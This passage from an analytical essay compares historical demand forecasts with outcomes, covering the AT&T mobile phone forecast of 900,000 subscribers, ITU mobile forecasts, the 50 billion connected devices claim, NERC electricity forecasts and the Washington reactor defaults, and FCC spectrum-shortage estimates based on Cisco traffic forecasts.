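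These versions could all be true, since AT&T could have passed a consultant's figure to its engineers and then to the regulator. But none of them reproduces the study, the price it assumed or its definition of a subscriber, so the attribution to McKinsey is plausible but poorly documented. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), from the newsletter So What?, applies the 900,000 to the whole world, as *The Economist* did in 1999. Other accounts from the 1990s refer only to the United States. The forecast ratio would be about 820 if the 900,000 were compared with the world total for 2000, which was about 740 million.

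AT&T's conduct only partly fits the usual account, in which the forecast persuaded it to abandon mobile phones. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* reports that AT&T offered Congress in 1979 to build 35 cellular systems covering 70 cities within five years, and that its subsidiary won the first licences. AT&T's cost calculations used systems of 50,000 and 70,000 users, so 35 of them would have served about two million people. AT&T lost the cellular business in 1984, when a court-supervised settlement split up the company and assigned cellular service to its regional successors. The forecast may have made AT&T less willing to fight for the business. The Cato Institute reports that when AT&T announced the break-up in early 1982, its chief executive did not know which side would get the cellular licences.

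McCaw used the same figures to justify buying. In the early 1980s a licence cost about $4.50 per resident of its territory. If 0.4% of residents subscribed and two licence holders split them equally, each holder would have paid about $2,300 per customer. Sheth and Sisodia put the typical subscriber's bill in 1985 at $197 a month, so a year's bills would have covered that. McCaw persuaded banks to accept licences as security for loans, partly by projecting cash flows from AT&T's data. In 1989 the company paid $350 per resident for a competitor's licences.

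### Why the early forecasts were too low

The number of American mobile phone subscribers rose from 340,000 at the end of 1985 to nearly 680,000 a year later, and passed 900,000 in 1987, thirteen years earlier than forecast. According to *#TBT* (Hill, 2020), it reached a million less than four years after the commercial launch in October 1983. Many other early estimates assumed that 1 or 2% of people would subscribe, and also put the 1990 total below a million. In 1984, a manager at Telephone and Data Systems, a rival telephone company, seemed boastful for forecasting over 2 million subscribers by 2000, about one-fiftieth of the actual number.

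Phones were still expensive in those years. In *When cell phones were a “hot new industry”*, Yuan and Pressman (2020) quote a 1984 article that gave a price of $2,500 and expressed concern that prices would not fall fast enough. American networks did not begin moving to digital technology until 1993, and each area had only two operators. Later price cuts and new competitors therefore cannot explain why the market passed the forecast thirteen years early, but they explain why it went on to exceed the forecast by a factor of more than 100.

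Counting only business users, a common explanation for the low forecasts, would not account for the whole error. Business users bought 71% of the cellular phones sold in the United States in 1988, and personal users bought 25%. By 1994 the two groups were about equal, at 46% and 47% of customers. There were about 20 million subscribers in total, so roughly 9 million were business customers, ten times the number forecast for the entire country in 2000.

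*Non-Urban Mobile Radio Market Demand Forecast* (Castruccio and Cooper, 1982), a study for NASA, shows how a forecaster's list of users limits the total. Castruccio and Cooper surveyed police forces and businesses in 73 randomly chosen rural counties, scaled the results up to all of non-urban America and applied growth rates. They measured traffic in erlangs (one erlang is one channel in constant use). They forecast that two-way radio, which police and companies used to talk to their own vehicles, would grow from 5,904 erlangs in 1981 to 108,235 in 2000, an 18-fold increase. Mobile telephones would grow from 723 to 2,616, less than fourfold, and make up 2% of the total. The forecast covered only rural areas, and they expected cellular networks to serve the cities. But past growth was a poor guide to telephone demand, because the regulator had allotted mobile telephones so few channels that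 operators had to turn customers away. One telephone company in the study had a full system and a long waiting list.

Errors in the number of users and in what each one pays can also partly offset each other. If AT&T's forecaster assumed the 1985 bill of $197 a month, 900,000 subscribers would have spent $2.1 billion a year. Around 1999, analysts at the bank Lehman Brothers expected bills of about $45 a month for voice calls, at which 100 million subscribers would spend $54 billion a year. The revenue forecast would then have been too low by a factor of 25, compared with more than 100 for the subscriber forecast. Vanston and Rogers observed in 1995 that average bills were falling faster than prices, which suggests that new subscribers used their phones less than earlier ones.

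### The ITU's record of forecasts

The forecasts of the 1990s are better documented. Tim Kelly, an analyst at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, collected them from the trade press. Kelly (1996), in *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, set forecasts published around 1991 and 1992 against the results:

| Forecast of 1991–92 | Level forecast | Situation in 1995 |
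|---|---|---|
| European subscribers to GSM, a digital standard, by 1995 | 1.9 million | over 7 million by mid-year |
| European cellular subscribers by 2000 | 11.5, 16 and 20 million (three consultancies) | over 19 million by mid-year |
| World cellular subscribers by 2000 | 100 million | probably over 75 million by year-end |
| Yearly growth of the cellular market | 15% | 48.8% on average since 1991 |

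The GSM forecast was too low by a factor of at least 3.7 after three or four years. Subscriber numbers had reached two of the three European forecasts for 2000 by mid-1995, and had nearly reached the highest. By the end of 2000 Western Europe had well over 200 million subscribers, so even the highest forecast was too low by a factor of more than ten.

Kelly chose these examples to show mistakes, so they say little about how often forecasters were wrong. The second set is a fairer test, because nobody knew the outcome when Kelly published it. It contains five forecasts from 1995 of the world total in 2000. The ITU later counted about 740 million subscriptions:

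| Forecaster | Forecast for 2000 | Implied growth a year | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola | 200 million | 24.0% | 3.7 |
| MTA-EMCI | 246 million | 28.3% | 3.0 |
| ITU | 260 million | 29.5% | 2.8 |
| AT&T | 300 million | 32.7% | 2.5 |
| Ericsson | 350 million | 36.1% | 2.1 |

All five forecasts were too low, although MTA-EMCI's ratio somewhat overstates its error because the outcome includes a new type of digital service that the forecast left out. The timing errors look milder, since subscriptions worldwide passed 200 million during 1997 and 350 million early in 1999, about two to three years earlier than forecast. An equipment maker that had planned for 200 million phones in 2000 would still have had too few factories.

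Every forecaster expected growth to slow sharply. If the average annual growth of 48.8% from 1991 to 1995 had continued from the 1995 base of just under 80 million subscribers, the total in 2000 would have been about 580 million, with a forecast ratio of 1.3. This crude top-down forecast would have been more accurate than all five specialists' forecasts. The method is not safe in general, since the same rule gives more than 4 billion for 2005, about twice the actual number.

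Forecasters had some reason to expect a slowdown, because growth had already faltered once. Kelly describes a "double peak", in which the growth rate fell and then rose again from early 1993 in nearly every country. American growth dropped to 32% in 1992 and recovered to 46% in 1993. A forecaster who applied the ceiling formula for adoption curves at the end of 1992 could have set the ceiling too low. With the doubling of 1986 as the early growth rate (0.69 on a logarithmic scale), the 32% of 1992 as the current rate (0.28), and about 11 million subscribers, the estimated ceiling is 0.69 × 11 / (0.69 − 0.28), or about 18 million. The United States had 20 million subscribers two years later.

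Long-range forecasts became more accurate as adoption progressed, though they stayed too low for years. In 1993 analysts expected the American market could reach 25 million subscribers by 1997, but in 1995 the FCC cited an industry announcement that it already had. Gregson, in *Lehman Brothers Revises Wireless Growth Estimates for the Positive*, reports that the bank raised its forecast of American adoption in 2007 from 50% to 70%. By October 2008 there were nearly 266 million subscriptions, about 87 for every 100 people. Lehman's error was much smaller than those of the 1980s, but when it made the forecast a third of Americans already had a mobile phone, and it could look at Finland, where 62% did.

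### What made the market larger

Kelly attributes the growth to several changes that reinforced each other, and few of them were visible in sales data beforehand.

Operators cut prices and designed tariffs for people who made few calls. In the Philippines, which had five operators, the monthly charge for a mobile phone with 20 free minutes was less than half the cost of a fixed line. The number of mobile subscribers there more than doubled in 1995. A three-minute call cost less than 20 US cents on average in several Asian countries and over $1.50 on a European digital network, so forecasters who looked only at Europe saw a much more expensive product.

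Governments also licensed new competitors. Japan opened handset sales to competition in April 1994 and admitted new operators in 1995, and its subscribers rose from 4.3 million to 8.05 million in a year. In the United States, two operators had charged nearly identical prices in most regions. The FCC's *Telecommunications @ the Millennium* estimated that 94% of Americans could choose among three or more operators by 1999, up from 33% in 1996 and none in 1994. A forecaster in 1981 could hardly have predicted when regulators would admit new operators.

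Digital networks let operators serve more customers, and common standards made equipment cheaper. The German and Italian markets grew quickly only after they gave up home-grown standards that had not become popular abroad. In Hong Kong, a shortage of radio channels had held back sales, so part of the new growth was existing demand that operators could now meet.

These changes brought households into the market. Kelly writes that operators first aimed the service at drivers and travelling professionals, and that by 1996 teenagers and grandmothers in Hong Kong commonly carried phones. It is reasonable to infer from the forecasters' numbers that they had assumed a business market, though Kelly does not say so.

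Surveying households would not have produced an accurate forecast. Gallup's *Misjudging Cellphone Adoption* reports that in 2000, half of older Americans and 18% of those under 30 said they would never own a mobile phone. By 2018, only 5% of Americans did not have one. Some of the older respondents had died by then and may never have owned one, but deaths can't explain much of the error among people under 30.

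### The forecast of 50 billion devices

Hans Vestberg, then Ericsson's chief executive, told shareholders in April 2010 that the world would have 50 billion connected devices by 2020. Ericsson's argument was that anything that benefits from a network connection would get one. Dave Evans, Cisco's chief futurist, published the arithmetic for the same number in a 2011 paper, *The Internet of Things*:

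| | 2003 | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population (billions) | 6.3 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Connected devices per person | 0.08 | 1.84 | 3.47 | 6.58 |
| Connected devices (billions) | 0.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 |

Evans seems to have calculated this forecast from the top down, although it looks bottom-up. The totals double every five years, and the devices per person are those totals divided by the population. Evans cited research that found the internet doubling in size every 5.32 years, but that research used routing data, which record how networks connect to each other, not how many devices people own. The rate also doesn't match the table. At that pace, the 500 million devices of 2003 would have become 1.2 billion in 2010, a tenth of the figure that Evans used as the starting point for the next decade.

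The market research firm IoT Analytics later estimated 8.8 billion connected devices in 2010 and 21.7 billion in 2020. About 10 billion of the 2020 total were phones, tablets and computers, including landline phones. The other 11.7 billion were objects such as meters, cars, speakers and industrial sensors. The error splits into two parts:

- The starting level was too high, with a ratio of 8.8 / 12.5 = 0.70.
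- Growth was too high. Devices multiplied by 2.5 in ten years instead of 4, a ratio of 0.62.

The population forecast was slightly low, at 7.6 billion against an actual 7.8 billion or so, and there were 2.8 devices per person instead of the 6.58 forecast. Together these put the number of devices at 0.43 times the forecast. IoT Analytics expected 21 billion connected objects by the end of 2025 and 39 billion in 2030. If that holds, the total number of connected devices will reach 50 billion around 2030, ten years later than forecast.

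The forecasters lowered the number well before 2020. Ericsson's *Mobility Report* of June 2015 expected 26 billion devices in 2020, a ratio of 0.83, though the company still described 50 billion as a vision it was on the way to reaching. In 2016 Evans, who had left Cisco, cut the forecast to 30 billion, but many people kept quoting 50 billion.

The definition of a device also changed. By 2015 Ericsson counted objects that could communicate in both directions using internet protocols, plus traditional landline phones. Gartner, a research firm, left out phones, tablets and computers, and forecast 20.8 billion for 2020. The actual number of such objects was 11.7 billion, a ratio of 0.56, although Gartner's forecast looks almost identical to the actual total of 21.7 billion for all devices. Manufacturers were also selling roughly 20 billion radio tags a year, most of them labels on clothes and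 other goods that respond only when a reader scans them. Counting these tags would bring the actual total much closer to the 50 billion forecast. A forecast with such a loosely defined unit is hard to prove wrong, and a planner could not have used it to decide how much network capacity to build.

### What forecasters could have known

The forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020 required objects other than phones and computers to grow from 0.8 billion to 40 billion, or 48% a year for a decade, if phones and computers reached 10 billion. These other objects grew by 31% a year. Mobile phone subscriptions had grown by about 52% a year throughout the 1990s, so anyone who used mobile phones as the reference class for connected objects would have found 50 billion reasonable.

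The forecasters' commercial interests were not a reliable guide to the direction of their errors either. Ericsson and Cisco had a motive to forecast many connected devices because they would sell equipment for them. But Motorola and Ericsson also sold mobile phones, and their forecasts for 2000 were too low. Ericsson's 1995 forecast was the highest of the five and was still too low by a factor of 2.1. Correcting its 2010 forecast of connected devices by the same factor would have raised it to 105 billion.

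Evidence of people already waiting or paying would have been more useful. In New York some customers waited years for the old mobile telephone service, and others never got it. In January 1979 AT&T began a market trial in Chicago with 2,000 customers to measure how many businesses of each type would subscribe and how they responded to price. In April 1981 FCC commissioner Fogarty wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph R. Fogarty* (1981) that the Chicago tests indicated substantially more demand than anyone had anticipated. At about the same time, McCaw found the forecast of 900,000 in the regulator's files. A careful forecaster would have concluded from this evidence that 900,000 was too low, though not that it was too low by a factor of 100.

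Connected objects had no comparable queue of buyers. People wanted particular products, such as an electricity meter that reported its own readings, and each product had its own price and competed with unconnected alternatives. Forecasting total demand therefore required dozens of separate adoption rates, most of which had no sales data behind them in 2010. The starting count of 12.5 billion devices was also doubtful. Evans divided it by the 2 billion people then using the internet and treated the result, 6.25 devices each, as a sign of how connected the world had become. A household survey could have tested that figure in 2010. Mobile operators, by contrast, knew how many subscribers they had from billing records, though not how much data those subscribers would one day use.

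Demand for mobile phones was not evidence of demand for similar products such as the satellite phones of Iridium and ICO, which Kelly listed among the big unknowns in 1996. People clearly wanted to make calls away from home, and forecasters had underestimated this demand for a decade, but cellular networks by then met most of it at a lower price.

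## Electricity demand forecasts since the 1950s

American electricity companies had to publish a new demand forecast every year, which forecasters of mobile phones rarely had to do. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry body that oversees grid reliability, has published a ten-year forecast every year since 1974, so its record shows how forecasters respond to being wrong. Demand for electricity should also be easier to forecast than demand for a new product, because utilities meter every customer and had decades of sales data.

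### Growth that kept slowing

In 1956 the United Nations published a forecast of world electricity use in the proceedings of a conference on atomic energy. The world used about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 1952, and the forecasters expected 5,000 in 1975 and 19,000 in 2000. According to Bloomberg's *Over-Estimating the Short Term and Under-Estimating the Long Term* (2021), the forecast was 7% too low for 1975 and almost 49% too high for 2000. The forecasters expected growth to slow to about 5.5% a year after 1975, but it slowed to about 3.5%. Electricity use grew 3.1% a year in the two decades after 2000, and at that rate it would have reached 19,000 terawatt-hours around 2013.

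Growth in American electricity demand slowed even more. Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) gives average growth of 9.3% a year in the 1950s, 7.3% in the 1960s, 4.6% in the 1970s, 2.8% in the 1980s, 2.2% in the 1990s and 0.7% in the 2000s. A forecaster who assumed at the start of each decade that the previous decade's growth rate would continue would have overestimated demand at the end of the decade all five times, by between 6% and 29%.

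### How utilities made their forecasts

A utility can forecast its sales by multiplying the number of customers of each type by what each one uses. Suppose it serves 100,000 homes that use 8,000 kilowatt-hours a year each. If it expects 2% more homes a year and 4% more use per home, it will forecast that annual sales rise from 0.8 to 1.44 terawatt-hours in ten years. If the number of homes grows as expected but use per home stays flat, sales reach only 0.98 terawatt-hours.

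Most utilities in the early 1970s forecast demand by drawing trend lines, without accounting for economic growth or the price of electricity, according to the US Office of Technology Assessment's *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984). After the 1973 oil embargo, forecasters began relating demand to prices, incomes and population. Many later moved to end-use models, which count buildings and appliances and estimate what each one uses. NERC surveyed the utilities and added up their forecasts, so its national total combined the results of very different methods.

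Adding up many forecasts reduces the error only if the errors are independent, and those of Pacific Northwest utilities in the early 1970s were not. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a planning agency that Congress created in 1980, some utilities hired consultants, some simply guessed, and many small ones relied on the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams. A committee of utilities added up the forecasts and reported the total to Bonneville, which thus received its own numbers back as if they were independent evidence.

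### The NERC fan

NERC's successive forecasts spread out like a fan when drawn on one chart. *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future* (Nelson, Peck and Uhler, 1989) revisited whether forecasters should have predicted the slowdown in demand growth, a question Nelson and Peck had studied in 1985. Every projection since 1974 had been too high, and the utilities had lowered their projected growth rate every year. *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, a brief from NREL, a US government energy laboratory, gives the projected rates from 1977. The ratios below assume that electricity use actually grew by 2.6% a year, its average both from 1973 to 1982 and in the 1980s.

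| Year of forecast | Growth forecast for the next ten years | Forecast ratio after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 5.7% a year | 0.74 |
| 1978 | 5.2% | 0.78 |
| 1979 | 4.7% | 0.82 |
| 1980 | 4.0% | 0.87 |
| 1981 | 3.4% | 0.93 |
| 1982 | 3.0% | 0.96 |
| 1983 | 2.8% | 0.98 |
| 1984 | 2.5% | 1.01 |
| 1985 | 2.2% | 1.04 |

From 1986 to 1992 the forecasts stayed between 1.9% and 2.2%.

Nelson and colleagues compared NERC's projections with those of simple, well-established models. A cruder benchmark is to assume that each decade's growth rate will continue into the next. In 1980, this would have produced a forecast of 4.2% to 4.6%, depending on the data series, which is slightly worse than NERC's 4.0%. Extrapolating only the years after 1973 would have worked much better, but in 1977 that meant giving four unusual years more weight than two decades of rapid growth.

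*NERC summary load forecasts*, a technical report by National Economic Research Associates and the University of Washington, attributes the optimism to an unexpected economic slowdown and to mistakes about price. It says forecasters either did not expect higher electricity prices to last or underestimated how strongly customers would respond to them. By the Office of Technology Assessment's figures, electricity use in 1982 was 1.26 times its 1973 level, but would have been 1.85 times that level if the 7.1% annual growth of 1960 to 1972 had continued. Its figures also show that prices rose by about 4% a year after inflation between 1970 and 1982. That rise would account for about nine tenths of the shortfall if the price elasticity of demand were 1, and less than half if it were 0.5.

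In *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, Hudson (1993) doubted that prices explained the slowdown in demand growth, because real prices in 1990 were close to their 1970 level and demand had not returned to its old growth rate. Hudson thought better information had changed behaviour. When a Houston utility gave tenants their own meters in apartment blocks where the landlord had paid the bill, their use fell by half. But Hudson also reproduces an industry estimate that falling prices added 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points to annual demand growth between 1986 and 1990, so prices probably affected demand both when they rose and when they fell.

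### Five reactors in Washington

Utilities ordered power stations to match these forecasts. In the Northwest, Bonneville and its customers announced a plan in 1968 for 20 nuclear plants and two coal plants. By 1974 the Washington Public Power Supply System, a consortium of public utilities, had agreed to build five reactors. In 1976 Bonneville formally warned its customers that by the mid-1980s it could not meet their growing demand without new supplies.

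PNUCC's *West Group Forecast of Power Loads and Resources* (1977) set out the utilities' case for the five reactors, which were to start up between 1980 and 1984. It added up each utility's own estimate and forecast that the region's load would grow by 4.5% a year, from 15,545 average megawatts in 1977–78 to 24,128 in 1987–88 (an average megawatt is one megawatt supplied all year round). The committee had lowered the previous year's forecast for 1986–87 by only 3%. It said it feared a low forecast more than a high one because a utility with too many plants on order could delay them, but one with too few might be unable to prevent a shortage.

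The Northwest Power and Conservation Council's *Economic and Demand Forecasts* puts the 1994 regional load at about 19,650 average megawatts. The Council's region is not identical to the committee's and is probably larger, yet its 1994 load was below the 19,770 that the committee had forecast for 1982–83 and about a fifth below what the committee had forecast for 1987–88.

Delaying the plants was expensive. The Supply System estimated the cost of all five reactors at $5 billion in 1975 and $24 billion in 1981. It finished only one, in 1984, and stopped work on two others when they were 65% and 76% complete. In August 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for the remaining two, the largest municipal bond default in American history at the time. Between 1979 and 1983, Bonneville raised its rates more than sixfold, largely to pay for the reactors. Higher rates discourage electricity use,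 so building plants to meet the forecast demand helped keep actual demand below the forecast.

The forecast was only one cause of the failure. Builders often had to redo work because engineers were still designing the plants during construction, and the consortium borrowed at very high interest rates to pay interest on earlier bonds. The default followed a ruling by the state's highest court that Washington's utilities had lacked the authority to sign the contracts. But better forecasts were available before the utilities signed. In January 1976 a study for the city of Seattle predicted that customers would use less electricity as its price rose and that conservation could replace new plants. The city council declined to take part in the last two reactors that July, when 88 other utilities signed up.

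### Official projections of nuclear capacity

A projection of nuclear capacity depends on total electricity demand and nuclear power's share of it, and American officials overestimated both. Resources, a policy magazine, noted at the end of 1967 that the US Atomic Energy Commission had consistently raised its long-range projection. In 1972 the Commission forecast 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The lower figure was well above the 580 gigawatts that American power stations of all kinds could supply in the summer of 1982.

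Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* puts actual nuclear capacity at 99 gigawatts in 1994, and it was about the same in 2000. The ratio of actual to forecast capacity was therefore between 0.07 and 0.12. In 1979 GAO, the auditing agency of Congress, projected 340 gigawatts by 2000, based on government expectations from before that year's reactor accident at Three Mile Island. The ratio for that projection was 0.29. GAO's most pessimistic scenario assumed that the government would issue no more construction permits and that utilities would finish every plant that already had one. Capacity would then have peaked at 152 gigawatts, about 50% more than the actual capacity in 2000.

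Utilities cancelled over 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983. The cost of a reactor had risen more than fivefold after inflation, so many utilities would have cancelled some units even if demand had grown faster. They still built more capacity than they needed, and spare capacity above peak demand rose from about 21% in 1973 to 33% in 1982.

### Too low, then too high again

By the late 1980s NERC's forecasts were too low. Electricity use grew by about 3% a year between 1986 and 1991, while the utilities kept forecasting 2%. Even their forecasts for the following year were too low, by 2.1% in 1987 and 3.0% in 1988. Hudson found that each time, the utilities raised their forecasts by little more than the latest error and barely changed the long-term growth rate they predicted. Low forecasts had also become safer for utilities than high ones, because regulators had refused to let some utilities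 charge customers for unneeded plants.

Hudson warned that demand was more likely to exceed the forecasts than to fall short, partly because even detailed bottom-up forecasts left out new uses of electricity. Demand did exceed NERC's forecast for the 1990s, but only slightly. It grew 2.2% a year instead of the forecast 2.0%, which over ten years makes demand about 1.02 times the forecast.

*NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2004) claimed that NERC had underestimated the growth of the summer peak in every five-year and ten-year forecast since 1983 that could be checked. A reader objected in the magazine's *Letters to the Editor* that NERC assumes average temperatures, while actual peaks depend on the weather. The reader added that NERC's forecasts leave out factories that have agreed to switch off in a shortage, although these usually keep running and so count toward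 the actual peak.

Weather is a weak explanation for a one-sided record because it should produce errors in both directions. Factories are a stronger explanation, because forecast growth would be lower if the comparison started from an actual peak that included them. The record is also weaker evidence of poor forecasting because the forecast periods overlap. Ten-year forecasts made in 1983 and 1984 cover nine of the same years, so one long period of strong growth could make all of the forecasts too low.

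Soon after this dispute, the forecasts were too high again. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2018), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, examined the long-term forecasts that twelve western utilities had made in the mid-2000s. Most had overestimated the growth of both total use and peak demand, largely because they expected too much economic growth. The complexity of a utility's method was only mildly correlated with its accuracy, much as Ascher had found in the 1970s. The recession that began in 2007 hit every utility, so the twelve cases are not independent tests.

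The Rocky Mountain Institute, a research group that promotes clean energy, found that utilities' forecasts had been about 1% too high for each year ahead, or 10% after a decade, according to Utility Dive. Ken Seiden of the consultancy Navigant blamed models that assume past relationships will continue, and recommended forecasting bottom-up from separate components such as solar panels and electric cars. Bottom-up forecasting has its own risks. New England's grid operator, after allowing for solar panels and efficiency, forecast that total use would fall by 0.6% a year for a decade. S&P Global Commodity Insights' *US National Power Demand Study* (2025) shows that NERC's forecasts since 2004 were too high for long periods, and that some later ones were too low, as demand from data centres began to push forecasts up.

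After the reactor failure, the Northwest Power and Conservation Council built a detailed bottom-up model that divided commercial buildings alone into 960 components, by building type, use, fuel, age and supplier. For 1994 to 1998, its forecast of total sales, excluding sales to the large industries that buy directly from Bonneville, was 1.0% too high on average. Its forecasts of commercial sales were 5.5% too high for public utilities and 4.5% too low for private ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out. In a 2001 review, the Council conceded that simpler methods could probably forecast the totals just as well, and that it had too little data to check the forecasts for individual uses.

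The Council also replaced the single forecast with a range. Sales in 1994 fell inside the middle part of the range in each of its earlier plans except the 1986 plan, which was too low. The 1986 forecast was made during a slump in the region's timber industry and missed the growth of its electronics industry over the next eight years.

### Slow revision in one direction

If forecasters use everything they know, the direction of their next revision should be unpredictable, because they would already have made any change they expected. NERC's growth forecast changed eleven times between 1977 and 1989, and every change was downward. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of eleven downward changes would have been about one in 2,000. The forecast took three years to fall halfway from 5.7% to the actual rate of 2.6%, and another four to fall below it.

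Each NERC forecast covers a different decade, so some of the decline could have been correct. Forecasts for a single year avoid this problem. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review* lists forecasts of 1990 electricity sales from successive editions of the government's outlook. The 1982 edition forecast 2,811 terawatt-hours, and the next four lowered this to 2,739, 2,738, 2,651 and 2,608. The forecast then rose to 2,689 by the 1989 edition. Sales were about 2,670 by the industry's count, so the first forecast was 5% too high and the fifth was 2% too low.

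Forecasters may revise their forecasts slowly because they cling to old assumptions, but combining many forecasts can also produce a slow decline. If all utilities begin by forecasting 5.7% growth and a quarter of them switch to 2.6% each year, the combined forecast falls steadily for four years, even though each utility corrects its own in a single step.

A planner could have tried to use this pattern by assuming that forecasts would be revised as much over the next three years as over the last three. In 1980 this rule would have lowered NERC's growth forecast from 4.0% to 2.3%, much closer to the actual 2.6%. In 1985 it would have lowered the forecast from 2.2% to 1.4%, just as growth was rising to almost 3%.

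## Mobile data forecasts and the allocation of radio spectrum

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed, partly because of a claim that internet traffic was doubling every three months. Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year. A company that used the popular figure to plan two years ahead would have prepared for 256-fold growth but seen about fourfold growth. The claim came partly from false reports by WorldCom, a telephone company in a unique position to observe the traffic. *Overestimating Wireless Demand* (Mehta and Musey, 2015) recounts that officials and journalists repeated the reports without hard data, and that the secrecy of WorldCom's figures made them seem more credible. Many of the companies that had built the fibre networks went bankrupt.

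Surplus fibre wastes investors' money, but it doesn't stop anyone from laying more. Radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that carry wireless signals, is fixed. When a government licenses a band to one phone company, the band is no longer available to broadcasters, the military or Wi-Fi users in the same area. American authorities have taken between six and thirteen years to free a band for new users, so they have to rely on long-range traffic forecasts, as a regulator rationing AI chips would.

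### Cisco's forecasts

The most widely cited forecasts of mobile data came from Cisco, one of the two companies that had predicted 50 billion connected devices. Cisco worked bottom-up from the number of devices. It multiplied that number by the share of owners who would use each application, the minutes each user would spend on it, and the kilobytes it would use per minute. For example, if 200 million people own smartphones, half of them watch video, and each viewer watches 300 minutes a month at 2,000 kilobytes a minute, video generates 60 billion megabytes, or 60 petabytes, a month. Cisco also estimated how much traffic would go over Wi-Fi instead of the phone companies' networks.

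Mehta and Musey had no readings from the networks, so they had to compare seven successive Cisco forecasts with the company's own later estimates and projections. They found 19 overestimates, averaging 103 petabytes a month, and 10 underestimates, averaging 81. This is fairly weak evidence of bias. If overestimates and underestimates had been equally likely, 19 or more of the 29 comparisons would still have been overestimates about 7% of the time, and successive forecasts for the same year are not independent. The averages also give the most weight to the latest years, when traffic was heaviest.

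Some individual misses were much larger. In February 2012 Cisco forecast that mobile networks in Western Europe would carry 366 petabytes that December. A year later it put the figure at 181, a forecast ratio of 0.49 after ten months. Even if Cisco had expected traffic to double within a year, it would have expected growth by a factor of only 1.8 over ten months, so much of the error was probably in its estimate of existing traffic.

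Cisco attributed its lower forecasts to new pricing plans that charged for heavy use, to more traffic moving to Wi-Fi and to a slowdown in new mobile connections for laptops. Laptops mattered because a computer with a mobile data card used 56 times as much data as an ordinary phone, according to the FCC's *Mobile Broadband* (2010), a paper by the American regulator's staff.

Cisco (2016) defended its record, writing that its initial projections had been within 10% in each of the previous five years. That cannot be true of Western Europe in 2012, and Cisco's errors were larger at longer horizons. Bazelon and McHenry (2015), in *Substantial Licensed Spectrum Deficit (2015-2019)*, a study for the American wireless industry, found that Cisco's four-year-ahead forecasts for the United States had been 5%, 24% and 16% too high. These errors are still small compared with those in the mobile phone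 forecasts of the 1990s.

### The predicted American shortage

In 2010 the FCC set a target of 500 megahertz (MHz) of additional spectrum for broadband within ten years, including 300 MHz for mobile use within five. In a calculation published that October to support the target, its staff averaged three outside forecasts of growth in American mobile traffic between 2009 and 2014. Cisco expected 47-fold growth, Coda Research 35-fold and the Yankee Group 23-fold, so the average was 35-fold.

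An operator can also carry more data by building more cell sites (masts and rooftops with radio equipment) or by installing technology that sends more data over the same frequencies. The staff expected 1.4 times as many sites and twice the efficiency, so the spectrum in use for data would have to grow by a factor of

35 / (1.4 × 2) = 12.5

The staff estimated that operators had used 57 MHz for data in 2009 and would need 708 MHz in 2014. With another 113 MHz for voice calls, the total came to 822 MHz after rounding. Operators had licences for 547 MHz, so the staff predicted a shortage of 275 MHz.

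The three forecasts behind the average differed widely. The same formula gives a shortage of 37 MHz with the Yankee Group's forecast, 266 MHz with Coda's and 520 MHz with Cisco's. The starting figure of 57 MHz mattered as much, because every megahertz added to it raises the result by 12.5 MHz. Operators did not report how they divided their spectrum between calls and data, so the staff assumed that a third of the 170 MHz in use was for data.

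The staff also considered the possibility that networks had been only 70% full in 2009, which would lower the starting figure to 40 MHz and the shortage to about 66 MHz. New spectrum would then save operators about $30 billion on extra cell sites, instead of $120 billion. The paper included this calculation, but its conclusion gave only the shortage of nearly 300 MHz and a benefit of more than $100 billion.

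### Accurate on traffic, inaccurate on spectrum

In June 2015 CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, announced that the FCC's forecast had come true. Next TV's *CTIA* reported that the forecast for 2014 was 562 petabytes a month and the outcome was 563. The FCC had never published the 562 figure. Bazelon and McHenry calculated it by multiplying Cisco's 2009 estimate for North America, 16 petabytes a month, by the 35-fold growth the FCC had forecast. The 563 figure was also a Cisco estimate.

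Tim Farrar, a telecommunications consultant, replied the same month in *I come to bury Caesar, not to praise him…* (Farrar, 2015) that the FCC had forecast growth for the United States, and that Cisco put actual American growth at 32-fold. CTIA's own survey, which covered companies with 97.8% of subscriber connections, found that traffic had grown 10.5-fold between 2010 and 2014, less than the 13.9-fold implied by the FCC's forecast. CTIA had already cautioned, in a footnote to the paper behind its announcement, that the survey was voluntary and did not capture every company's traffic.

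The forecast ratio is therefore 0.91 by Cisco's estimates and 0.76 by CTIA's. Both are good results for a forecast of 35-fold growth in five years. Fortune (2016) reported that American traffic more than doubled in 2015, to almost 10 trillion megabytes. If traffic grew steadily that year, it reached the level the FCC had forecast for 2014 about four months late, which is an even smaller error.

The spectrum forecast was much worse. The outcomes below are Bazelon and McHenry's estimates, except for traffic growth, which is Cisco's:

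| | 2009 | Forecast for 2014 | Outcome in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data traffic compared with 2009 | 1 | 35 times | 32 times |
| Cell sites | 245,912 | 344,904 | 298,055 |
| Efficiency (bits per second per hertz) | 0.625 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| Spectrum in use for data | 57 MHz | 708 MHz | 285 MHz |
| Spectrum in use for voice | 113 MHz | 113 MHz | 63 MHz |
| Total spectrum in use | 170 MHz | 822 MHz | 348 MHz |

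Operators carried nearly all the forecast traffic with 42% of the forecast spectrum and fewer cell sites than the FCC expected. (The lower efficiency may not be a real shortfall, because Bazelon and McHenry cut the theoretical figures by 20% to reflect real conditions.) Farrar calculated that with the actual traffic and number of sites, the FCC's formula would have given 861 MHz, about two and a half times what operators used. The error was therefore in the formula or its starting figure, and a better traffic forecast would not have removed it.

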